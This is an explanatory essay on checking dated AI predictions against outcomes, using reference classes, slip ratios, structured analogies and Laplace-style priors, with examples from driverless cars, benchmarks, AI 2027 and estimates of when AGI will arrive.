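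The forecasters underestimated revenue the most, partly because the survey gave them an old figure for OpenAI. But Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, the top of the range many of them used, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

These forecasters' general beliefs about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected AI to outperform people at every job by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were about as accurate. Someone can therefore be right about next year's scores and still be wrong about when AI will do most jobs.

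### Two forecasters grade themselves

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous ones. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent if the partial results count as misses, and 67 per cent if they count as hits. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were clear hits and five were partly right, so the hit rate is 20 per cent or 70 per cent, depending on how the partial results are counted.

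The State of AI Report gives some predictions generous partial credit. One 2025 prediction was that Donald Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. He issued an order that used lawsuits and funding to put pressure on such laws, but the Supreme Court did not find it unconstitutional. The report calls this prediction partly right, but most readers would probably call it a miss.

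A hit rate near one half can still reflect skill, because these forecasters choose events that are unlikely in any one year, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Someone who always said "no" would be right more often but wouldn't tell anyone much. The forecasters also explain each verdict, so readers can disagree.

The writers found that their misses were wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and by 2022 chips were at its centre. But when something is predicted to happen within twelve months, the date can hardly be wrong except by being too early. The writers may have underestimated AI just as often, but they never predicted the developments they didn't expect within a year, so those don't appear in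 the record.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, usefully describes quantities as well as events. It follows AI from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time AI systems have taken over AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail.

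*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that quantitative progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If that pace continued, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years, a slip ratio of 1.5. That is close to the average for the information technology projects described earlier, but it is based on less than a year of evidence. AI Futures Project was also grading its own scenario, though to its credit it published an unfavourable result.

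The 65 per cent figure also combines quite different errors. One of the graders, commenting at Second Thoughts, says that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, and by more than when the group did its grading. The group did worse on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because the writers did not yet know of a study by the research organisation METR, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The speed-up in late 2025 was about what they thought it had been in early 2025. Much of the error therefore came from overestimating the speed-up at the start, and less of it from misjudging how fast AI improved afterwards.

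### Do benchmarks come early and products late?

One popular explanation for these results fits only some cases. The idea is that benchmark scores rise sooner than people expect, while products and general-purpose systems arrive later. MATH and the missed deadlines for driverless cars fit this pattern, and the table below adds the cases that don't.

| Forecast | Kind | Forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
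| MATH score by 2025 | benchmark | too little |
| Cybench and OSWorld, end of 2025 | benchmark | too little |
| RE-Bench and FrontierMath, end of 2025 | benchmark | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | benchmark | slightly too much |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players by 2020 | game | too much |
| AI companies' revenue, end of 2025 | products | far too little |
| Folding laundry as well as the best people by about 2022 | robotics | too much |
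| Driverless cars, various dates | products | too much |

Individual forecasters provide further counterexamples. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 per cent. A writer at Planned Obsolescence, who answered the same 2025 survey as Epoch AI's forecasters, was somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, and noted that this was the opposite of the conventional wisdom. The State of AI Report's predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour also did slightly better than its predictions about research. Seven of the ten in the first group were clearly right, compared with nine of the 16 about research.

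Revenue is the hardest case for the explanation, but part of it can be saved. Customers will pay for an assistant that often makes mistakes if they can check its work, just as drivers paid for cars that steered themselves under supervision. Partial success also counts on a benchmark, where a model that solves 60 per cent of the problems scores 60 per cent, whereas a taxi that completes 60 per cent of its journeys is useless. Perhaps people expect too little of AI when partial success counts, and too much when a system has to work nearly every time without help.

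This version fits revenue, MATH, laundry and driverless cars. It doesn't fit SWE-bench Verified or Humanity's Last Exam, where partial success counted and the forecasts were still too high. It was also designed after the results were known, so it needs testing on forecasts that haven't come due.

Epoch AI suggests that another reason is that forecasters have less good data on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks. That would explain why they made larger errors about revenue and public concern, without implying a bias in either direction. If so, short-range forecasts of scores that researchers measure often should be the most reliable, and the 2025 results mostly fit this.

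These forecasts provide far fewer independent cases than their number suggests. The rapid improvement of large language models after 2020 explains the MATH results and most of the tasks for which the 2022 researchers' forecasts were too late. The driverless-car misses also share a cause. Surveying more people doesn't solve this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, but an unexpected breakthrough or a long delay would make most of them wrong together. With so few independent cases, a simple correction can easily make forecasts worse. Raising every benchmark forecast because of the MATH results would have improved accuracy on Cybench in 2025 but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified.

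## Which past cases should an AI prediction be compared with?

The best comparisons for an AI prediction are earlier promises of the same kind of outcome, over a similar length of time, by people with similar control over the work. There are rarely many of these, and reasonable people will disagree about which ones qualify. It is therefore safer to use two or three imperfect groups of past cases than to rely on one, and to choose the groups before looking at how the cases turned out.

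The choice of past cases can decide how likely a prediction looks. Waymo promised to open in five more cities in 2026, and it opened in all five. Someone judging that promise in advance would have thought success nearly hopeless if they used Rodney Brooks's chart of missed driverless-car dates, but likely if they used Waymo's two punctual openings in 2025.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one we use. People usually treat this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that rival theories have their own versions of the problem, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If he is right, a forecaster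 who calls her number a personal estimate still needs a reason to base it on Waymo's openings rather than on Brooks's chart.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone predicting many individual cases at once, though they can't solve it for any single case. A car insurer, for example, can group its customers in different ways and see which groupings predict accidents, but nobody has enough dated AI promises to do the same.

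*Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing a class of past cases already requires some idea of which events are similar. If that choice is subjective, we seem to have "inside-views all the way down". This objection is partly right, because preferring Waymo's openings to Brooks's chart takes some knowledge of driverless cars, which the outside view was supposed to work without. But seeing that a sixth city resembles a fifth takes much less knowledge than predicting an opening date from Waymo's engineering plans.

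A more practical worry is that people choose the class that suits them. A sceptic about OpenAI's automated researcher can compare it with driverless taxis and fusion reactors. A supporter can compare it with FrontierMath scores and the rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Both could describe their cases accurately and still keep trading comparisons, an exchange that forecasters call *reference-class tennis*.

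In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, Dan Lovallo recommends that a team, including its most senior decision maker, agree on its cases before anyone sees the answer. This is hard with AI because everyone in the argument already knows what happened to driverless cars. The sceptic and the supporter could still agree on what makes a case similar, and then accept every case that meets the description, including the inconvenient ones.

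### What people mean by "outside view"

Some people who appeal to the outside view have no reference class in mind. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, listed eight things he had heard people call the outside view. One was counting how often similar events had happened. Others were extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd of experts, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view.

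Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He based this on what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, so the fraction means little. His main complaint was that calling other methods by the same name gave them the good reputation that reference class forecasting had earned. Suppose someone says that things generally take longer than people expect, and doubles her estimate. She may be right, but unless she has looked at some data, the factor of two comes from intuition. Kokotajlo had no objection to intuition as long as people called it that. He wanted them to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using.

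He also distinguished a reference class from an *analogy*, which rests on fewer cases or a looser resemblance. By that standard, comparing an AI programme with ITER and the Human Brain Project is an analogy, as are most comparisons people make in arguments about AI.

One commenter thought the items on the outside list did have something in common, because they all involve looking for patterns, while those on the inside list involve looking for mechanisms. A reviewer replied that the distinction between inside and outside views had often improved their own judgment, and that people also misuse the word "truth" but don't give it up. The reviewer preferred a milder rule, that people should ask each other what they mean. Kokotajlo found this very sensible but stood by his stronger version. The milder rule is enough for judging dated predictions. Anyone who cites a base rate against a prediction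 should be able to say which cases they counted and how many there were.

### Five candidate classes

The records described so far provide five classes that someone might use for an AI prediction.

| Class | What is similar | What differs | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large engineering projects | Big budgets, public dates, many steps that depend on each other | The builders know the thing can be made | Somewhat later than promised |
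| Attempts at unsolved science | Nobody knows whether the method will work | Experiments are often slower, and funding grows less | Much later, or never |
| The speaker's earlier dates | Same habits, incentives and way of using words | Few cases, often about a different task | Depends on the speaker |
| AI product launches | Same companies and technology | A working version often exists before the announcement | Close to the date, unless the product has to work unaided |
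| Benchmark forecasts | Same fast-improving models | Partial success counts, and nobody has to rely on the result | On time or early |

Large engineering projects have by far the best data, so people are tempted to compare every prediction with them. They are a good match for a promise to finish a data centre by 2028, because engineers have built many large buildings full of computers. But nobody has built an automated researcher, so these projects are a poor match for a promise that the computers inside will do original research. If the research depends on the data centre, it makes sense to estimate the two parts separately, and the prediction can't come true until both have happened.

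It is hard to choose past cases for the class of unsolved science. In 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled fusion, and predicted commercial fusion power in about twenty years. He soon had to withdraw the announcement, and the prediction now has a slip ratio above 3.4. That case clearly belongs in the class, but ITER is less clear because its delays so far are better evidence about engineering than about physics. A class filled from memory will probably be too pessimistic, since big failures are easier to remember than problems that scientists solved on schedule.

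A speaker's earlier predictions are useful mainly for learning what she means by her terms. Someone who has followed Musk's promises knows to ask whether "unsupervised" allows for an employee in the passenger seat. Earlier predictions are less reliable for predicting delays. Waymo's record of meeting its dates, for example, improved completely once it had a working service to expand.

Predictions about AI product launches are usually compared with a few announcements that somebody found interesting, which are not a representative sample. Companies often announce a model when it is nearly ready, so a complete list of announcements would probably show a high success rate. That rate would be a poor guide to a launch that still depended on a breakthrough.

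When a prediction is about a benchmark score, the natural comparison is with past benchmark forecasts. Enough benchmarks have risen from low scores to high ones that researchers can study how long this usually takes. They have no such history for when a system becomes good enough to do a job unsupervised.

### How to choose between them

The best starting point is usually the kind of outcome promised. A prediction that a robot will score 80 per cent on a laboratory test has more in common with a forecast about a maths benchmark than with a promise of driverless taxis, even though robots and taxis are both physical machines. The forecasts in the previous section suggest, but don't prove, that people expect too much of systems that must work nearly every time without help.

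The right comparison also depends on whether the speaker knows how to do what they predict. If someone has already shown a version that works, even a slow or expensive one, the remaining work is mostly improvement, and other improvement projects are a fair comparison. If a necessary part is still missing, the cases should include promised inventions that never arrived. Outsiders often can't tell which situation a company is in, and the company itself can be wrong. When the situation is unclear, a judge should use both kinds of cases and accept a wider range of dates.

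Control over the work matters because a manager can move people and money when a project falls behind. Nobody can do that for a whole industry, though any of several companies can make a prediction about an industry come true.

One-year promises should also be compared with other one-year promises where possible. A company that promises something within a year has usually started building it and seen part of it work, while a ten-year promise may describe something that nobody has started. The slip ratio puts both on one scale by dividing by the promised time, but it doesn't account for this difference.

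Inputs such as researchers, money and computing power can grow much faster in AI than they did in the older cases. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* describes forecasts that start from classes such as "ambitious STEM technology" or notable mathematical conjectures and adjust for the growth of these inputs. Suppose past inventions took 20 years at a constant level of effort. A field that starts at that level and doubles its effort every year does 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, or 15, years' worth of work in its first four years, and passes 20 during the fifth.

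This calculation assumes that twice the effort produces twice the progress, which is generous, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It also applies only to a class that records how long inventions took. Slip ratios already include the growth, because a company that expects its computing power to double every year has presumably allowed for that in its date. Shortening the estimate to account for growth would count it twice.

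The most neglected consideration may be who will grade the result. If OpenAI grades its automated researcher itself, as it did the research intern, the chance that it will *announce* one by March 2028 could be quite high, whatever outsiders think of the system. A forecaster can't use a class of self-graded promises to estimate the chance that independent researchers will agree that OpenAI has built one. She should say which of the two chances she is estimating.

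### Close cases or many cases

The more of these conditions a case must meet, the fewer cases remain. Waymo has opened on time in seven cities out of seven, but so short a record is not conclusive. If its real chance of being on time were only 65 per cent for each city, it would still manage seven in a row about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ = 0.049). The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation treats the cities as independent when they share cars, software and managers.

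Averages have the same problem. The 22 Hong Kong roads with early estimates ran 58 per cent late on average, with a standard deviation of 103 percentage points. The *standard error*, a measure of how far the average could be off by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. Here it is about 22 points, so the average delay for such roads could easily be 30 or 90 per cent. For the 863 roads in 34 countries, the standard error is only about 3 points. A planner in Hong Kong therefore has to choose between a precise average for roads in general and an imprecise one for roads like hers.

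More data can't fix a badly matched reference class. With data on ten thousand road projects, we could calculate the average road delay almost exactly, but we would know no more about automated researchers. Widening a class is worthwhile only if the added cases were late or on time for roughly the same reasons as the closest ones.

A forecaster can keep the more distant cases but give them less weight, which avoids an all-or-nothing choice. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) describe this method for executives in *Deciding How to Decide* and call it *similarity-based forecasting*. Several people rate how similar each past case is to the new one, and a simple statistical procedure turns the ratings into a forecast. For example, if three past projects have slip ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4, and raters give them similarity scores of 8, 4 and 2 out of 10, the plain average of the ratios is 2.5. The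 weighted average is (8 × 1.5 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ 14, or 2.0, which is lower because the project with the highest ratio was the least similar.

The weights depend on the raters, so people can still skew the comparison toward the answer they want. Instead of leaving out an embarrassing case, a supporter of the prediction can give it a low rating, such as a 2. It would be sensible to have people rate the descriptions of past projects without knowing how late the projects were.

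### Do structured comparisons work?

Researchers have tested a few ways of using past cases systematically, though not on AI predictions. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts would end, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply predicted the outcome, while others listed similar past conflicts, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and said which of the possible outcomes its ending most resembled. For this second group, Green and Armstrong took the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the expert's forecast.

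Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, barely better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. The structured forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time. An earlier version, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), breaks down the results.

| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 32% |
| Structured, expert thought of one analogy | 38% |
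| Structured, expert thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

After listing their analogies, experts could also make their own predictions, which were right 42 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the rule. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted her own analogies. These predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. The experts apparently found relevant history and then ignored it, much as Seymour Fox had done with his knowledge of other textbook teams.

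The result is encouraging but fragile. The study covered only eight conflicts, and on the nurses' dispute the unaided experts did better, with 73 per cent against 57. The researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who could think of several analogies may have been more knowledgeable or more careful, which could explain some of their advantage. The experts were also predicting decisions, and the method may not work as well for dates.

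Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew in a study of private-equity investments. In a study of film revenues, they found that similarity-based forecasting did better than regression models, which predict revenue from a film's measured features.

Lovallo describes the film study in the McKinsey podcast. People saw little more than a poster and a short description of a film, and rated its similarity to about 40 others with a related genre, cast or story. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual variables, such as budget, the average error was 25 per cent. A studio head told Lovallo that his average error was 100 per cent, and that he usually compared a new film with one earlier film and never with more than two. The 100 per cent is doubtful, because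 in his example a film he expected to make $100 million made $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of 50 per cent of the forecast. An average error of 25 per cent would still be a large improvement on that.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity group forecast the return on a current investment step by step. The median forecast was about 50 per cent. The group then looked at the most similar past investments and found that its forecast was more than double their return. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but the article doesn't report what the investment eventually earned, so the exercise doesn't show which number was more accurate.

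The studies support looking for several past cases, but they don't settle whether to average them. Lovallo and colleagues found that a whole class of cases beat a few familiar ones. Green and Armstrong, however, tried four ways of pooling all 210 of their experts' analogies, three of them using the similarity ratings, and these were right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for each expert's closest analogy. The findings are compatible if the danger is stopping at the first case that comes to mind, because an expert who thinks of four conflicts and picks the closest has searched more widely than one who thinks of a single conflict.

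Another approach is to choose the class empirically. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) selects a group of similar companies for each company whose sales it forecasts, and prefers the groups for which the forecast distribution of sales comes closest to the actual one. This would be the best answer to reference-class tennis, because the choice would depend on how well each class predicts. But the method needs many cases with known results, and the AI predictions that have come due are still too few and too closely related.

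### A robot that does the chores

Suppose a start-up promises at the start of 2027 to sell "a robot that does the household chores" by the end of 2029. The next table applies the records from earlier sections to this promise.

| Class | Record | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Large engineering projects | Typical slip ratio of about 1.4 | Early 2031 |
| Driverless cars | Three of five companies delivered a driverless service, with slip ratios of 1.6, 2.2 and about 5 | Late 2031, 2033 or 2042, or never |
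| Benchmark forecasts | Of five forecasts for 2025, two were about right, two too low and one slightly too high | About 2029, perhaps sooner |

The dates differ so much partly because they refer to different kinds of robot. The benchmark date is for a robot that completes most items on a fixed list of chores in a test kitchen. The engineering date is for one that already works and only needs a factory. Most buyers would expect a robot they could leave alone in their own home with their own dishes. Driverless cars are the closest of the three comparisons for that robot, because it has to succeed nearly every time without supervision and, in this example, nobody had shown one when the start-up made its promise.

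The start-up may still do better than the car companies did. A robot that drops a plate does less harm than a taxi that hits a pedestrian, so customers may tolerate more mistakes, and the start-up is less likely to need a regulator's permission. It could also begin with two or three easy chores, as Waymo began with the suburbs of Phoenix. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about when robots would fold laundry, and a home contains many chores as awkward as that one.

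The start-up might also meet its date by having remote workers steer the robot through anything difficult. Whether that counts depends on what "does the chores" means, so the judge should settle the definition before choosing past cases for comparison. If the definition allows remote help whenever the robot gets stuck, Waymo's service is a fair comparison. But if the remote workers do most of the chores, the start-up is selling a remote cleaning service, and meeting the date would be little evidence of what AI can do.

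### What if nothing like it has happened before?

Some people object that advanced AI has no good reference class. *The Outside View's Domain* makes this case in an invented dialogue between Plato and an opponent, Phaecrinon. Phaecrinon complains that Kahneman generalised over cases as alike as flips of the same coin, while Plato is generalising from one process to another that works quite differently. Plato replies that pointing out differences is just the inferior inside view again. The dialogue satirises this reply, which would let anyone use any reference class and dismiss every objection to it.

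Lovallo takes nearly the opposite position. He says in the podcast that he has never met a problem for which he couldn't find a reference class, if necessary by abstracting a little. His example is EMI, the British music company that brought out the first CT scanner in the 1970s. The scanner was new, but EMI belonged with other companies that entered medical technology with a new product, and most of those do badly. EMI lost money and left the market. But Lovallo chose this example after the outcome was known. Any two things are also alike if we describe them abstractly enough, so finding a reference class is no achievement unless the class helps predict outcomes.

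People disagree about whether to rely on past cases when they understand little. Courtney and colleagues advise executives to do so when they don't know what causes success. For instance, they suggest that McDonald's study tobacco, gambling and firearms companies, because it couldn't predict how the public would react to fast food's part in obesity. Someone told Kokotajlo something similar about the rise of artificial general intelligence, that nobody had ever seen it and so outside-view considerations were all we had. He thought this "exactly backwards", because the outside view would work far better if we had seen many such events. Both points are sound, because people who lack a theory need past cases more but are also worse at telling which ones are relevant.

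The objection is stronger for some questions than others. Nobody has seen what happens after AI can do all research without human help, and the record of roads and driverless taxis is of little use in predicting it. But we can still compare a company's promise to build such a system by a certain date with other companies' promises, because the usual causes of delay apply even to an unprecedented system. The comparison would become unreliable if AI began to speed up its own development so much that those causes no longer mattered. Anyone who expects that should give evidence that it has started, because the people behind every late project could also have claimed that theirs was special.

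In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff accepts that no reference class is good and uses several weak ones. He was estimating the chance of a catastrophe, not its date, but the same method can be used for dated predictions. His classes include the effect of humans on other species, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and defects in consumer products, and he lists reasons for and against trusting each one. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes.

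He answers the charge of reference-class tennis by saying that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread still indicates a reasonable range. That is true only loosely. His highest figure is more than 1,600 times his lowest, and the truth may lie outside that range, since all the classes could be misleading in the same direction. The exercise is useful for showing which comparison a person has to believe to reach a given answer. In his case, people who expect the worst have to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals.

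The same method applies to OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher. The records of large engineering projects, unsolved science and driverless cars all suggest a later date. Anyone who expects OpenAI to meet the target has to think that building an automated researcher is more like raising a benchmark score, or expanding a driverless taxi service to another city, than like putting the first driverless taxi on the road.

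## How does a record become a probability for a date?

The simplest method is to use the share of similar promises that were kept on time, with a small correction, as the chance that the next one will be kept on time. To get the chance for a later date, a forecaster also has to estimate how late such projects run and how many are never finished. If nobody has reached a comparable goal, she can instead estimate the chance of success in the first year of trying and lower it with each year of failure. The arithmetic is simple in all three cases, but the inputs are so uncertain that reasonable choices can give very different answers.

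### Hits and misses

If k of n past promises came true by their dates, the natural estimate for the next one is k/n. This works badly for short records, since a company that had kept its only promise would seem certain to keep the next. Forecasters often use the *rule of succession* instead, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow:

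chance of a hit = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record, so the company gets a chance of 2/3 instead of 1. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

| Record | Hits | k/n | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, all graded predictions | 33 of 69 | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| State of AI Report, predictions made in 2025 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 25% |
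| Waymo's recent city openings | 7 of 7 | 100% | 89% |
| Brooks's chart of driverless-car dates | 0 of 18 | 0% | 5% |

For the 69 predictions, the correction matters much less than how one counts the partly right ones. The State of AI Report has nine more predictions open for 2027, and at the strict rate about four should be hits.

The rule assumes that every prediction, including the new one, has the same chance of coming true, which is doubtful here. Among the predictions made up to 2024, seven of the ten about industry came true, but only two of the eight about geopolitics and investment did. The rule gives 67 per cent for the first group and 30 per cent for the second, so 48 per cent would be a poor estimate for a prediction about a takeover.

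The rule also treats outcomes as independent, although one surprise in the chip market could decide several predictions at once. If we accept both assumptions, the underlying hit rate has a 95 per cent chance of being between about 36 and 59 per cent. For the ten predictions from 2025 alone, the range would be 6 to 52 per cent.

Finally, the rule assumes that every hit rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before anyone looks at the record. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that many processes rarely succeed, so rates very close to zero deserve extra weight. That extra weight makes little difference with 69 cases and a hit rate near one half, but it matters for Brooks's chart, where the entire 5 per cent comes from the imaginary hit.

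### Allowing for delay and abandonment

A hit rate treats a promise kept a week late like one that nobody ever keeps. To estimate the chance of delivery by a later date, we need two more inputs. Let c be the share of similar promises that never arrive, and let F(x) be the share of the delivered ones whose slip ratio is x or less. If the promise was for T months, then:

chance of delivery by month t = (1 − c) × F(t/T)

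Suppose a company promises a product in 24 months. Assume that 40 per cent of such products never arrive, the same as the share of textbook teams that Seymour Fox recalled had given up. Assume too that the slip ratios of the products that do arrive have a median of 1.6 and follow a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the delivered products have slip ratios between 1.0 and 2.6. I assume the lognormal shape for convenience and know of no evidence that AI promises follow it.

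A product delivered by the deadline has a slip ratio of 1 or less. The logarithm of 1 is 0.94 standard deviations below the logarithm of the median ratio, 1.6, and 17.4 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. Only 60 per cent of products are ever delivered, so the chance of delivery by the deadline is 60 per cent of 17.4 per cent, or about 10 per cent. By month 48 the slip ratio can be up to 2, and 67.2 per cent of delivered products fall within that limit, so the chance of delivery by then is about 40 per cent.

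If the product has not been delivered by month 24, we remove the cases in which it arrived on time. The chance of delivery by month 48 then falls from 40.3 per cent to (40.3 − 10.4) ÷ (100 − 10.4), or 33 per cent. The drop is small because we already expected a miss.

| Still undelivered at month | Chance of delivery in the next 12 months | Chance of delivery ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% |
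| 12 | 10% | 60% |
| 24 | 18% | 55% |
| 36 | 18% | 45% |
| 48 | 14% | 33% |
| 60 | 10% | 22% |

When the deadline passes, the product is more likely to arrive within the next year than it was at the start of either of the previous two years, even though it has become less likely to arrive at all. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern for someone waiting for a bus that may not be running. A company that has missed a date may therefore be right that it has never been closer, even though its customers may have good reason to doubt that the product will ever arrive.

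The next table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | By month 24 | By month 48 | By month 48, if undelivered at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 10% never arrive | 16% | 61% | 53% |
| 70% never arrive | 5% | 20% | 16% |
| Median slip ratio 1.2 | 21% | 51% | 37% |
| Median slip ratio 3 | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| Standard deviation 0.25 | 2% | 49% | 48% |
| Standard deviation 1 | 19% | 35% | 20% |

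The chance of meeting the deadline ranges from 1 to 21 per cent, although none of these inputs is absurd for an ambitious product. The last two rows show the least intuitive result, that more uncertainty about the delay makes delivery on time more likely. This happens because the typical product is late, so a wider spread puts more products before the deadline. The wider spread also puts more products beyond month 48.

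The nuclear projects described earlier provide a check on the lognormal shape. Their median slip ratio was 1.4, and one in five had a ratio above 2.04. A lognormal curve through those two points implies that 23 per cent finished on time, but fewer than one in ten did. Builders often finish late and rarely finish early, an asymmetry that the curve misses near the deadline. If AI products are similar, the 10 per cent in the example is too high. A forecaster with good data on past projects can avoid this problem by reading F directly from the data. The nuclear record, with the same 40 per cent of failures, would give a chance below 6 per cent at the deadline and about 47 per cent at month 48.

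Reliable values of c are much harder to find than slip ratios. The classes Flyvbjerg built for the British government, including one of 172 roads, contained only completed projects. Such a class can show how far finished projects overran, but anyone who forecasts from its distribution alone is setting c to zero.

### Goals that nobody has reached

Neither formula works without earlier cases. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) offers a method for goals that have none and applies it to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A *prior* is a probability someone holds before considering the detailed evidence. Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because it uses only a few facts, mainly how long people have tried without success and how hard other ambitious goals turned out to be.

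The rule of succession can turn a record into a probability by counting each year of AI research so far as a failed attempt. However, before there is any record, the rule gives an even chance of success in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that it would also have given the Gherkin, a London office tower, an even chance of collapsing in its first year.

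The probability given by Laplace's rule also depends on how we divide up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If we count the decade as one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If we count each year as a trial, it is 11/21, or 52 per cent. They recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the division. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1 ÷ (1 + t/T), or one half in this example. They warn that the formula performs poorly when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

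Davidson deals with both problems by choosing the first year's chance of success, f, from outside evidence. After n failed years:

chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 1/f)

When f is one half, this is the rule of succession again. A forecaster with a smaller f was more doubtful from the start, so each failure surprises her less and lowers her estimate less. The chance of success within the next t years is t ÷ (n + t + 1/f − 1). Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference, because the chance for the first month is then about a twelfth of the chance for the first year.

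To choose f for AGI, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | most informative |
| Technologies that would transform work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Potentially transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | weakly informative |
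| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

He considers all four arguments fairly weak. The argument from conjectures has the best data, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He settles on a first-year chance of 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The 1/300 figure implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years.

By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI since the Dartmouth meeting in 1956. Suppose the chance of success in the first year, f, was 1/300. The chance of AGI in 2021 was then 1/364, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 16 ÷ (64 + 16 + 299), or 4.2 per cent. The chance by the end of 2036 would be 12 per cent with f at 1/50, and 1.5 per cent with f at 1/1,000.

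If 2026 also ends without AGI, the chance by 2036 falls to 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 per cent. AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, but the formula uses only the fact that those years ended without AGI. It leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are, which Davidson lists among the method's weaknesses. It is best to start with his result and then look at that evidence.

### Counting research instead of years

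A year in which ten thousand people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which a hundred do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial differently, as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. If research grows by a steady percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

As a benchmark for ordinary growth, he used the 4.3 per cent a year by which American research effort grew between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used about 11 per cent, based on the growth in published papers. At that pace, one calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years of trials. The 64 failed years become 159 and the 16 years to 2036 become 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (159 + 40 + 299), or 8 per cent.

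Past failures also count for more now, which partly offsets the increase, but the estimate still nearly doubles because the 299 in the formula stays the same. The 299 represents the initial doubt about how hard the goal is, and faster research reduces that doubt sooner.

The estimate is higher still when a trial is defined as a 1 per cent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train one system. Computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it, so Davidson expected a large share of all the trials to fall between 2020 and 2036. His central estimate was 15 per cent, although part of the rise in the estimate comes from starting the count later in some versions, which removes many of the failures.

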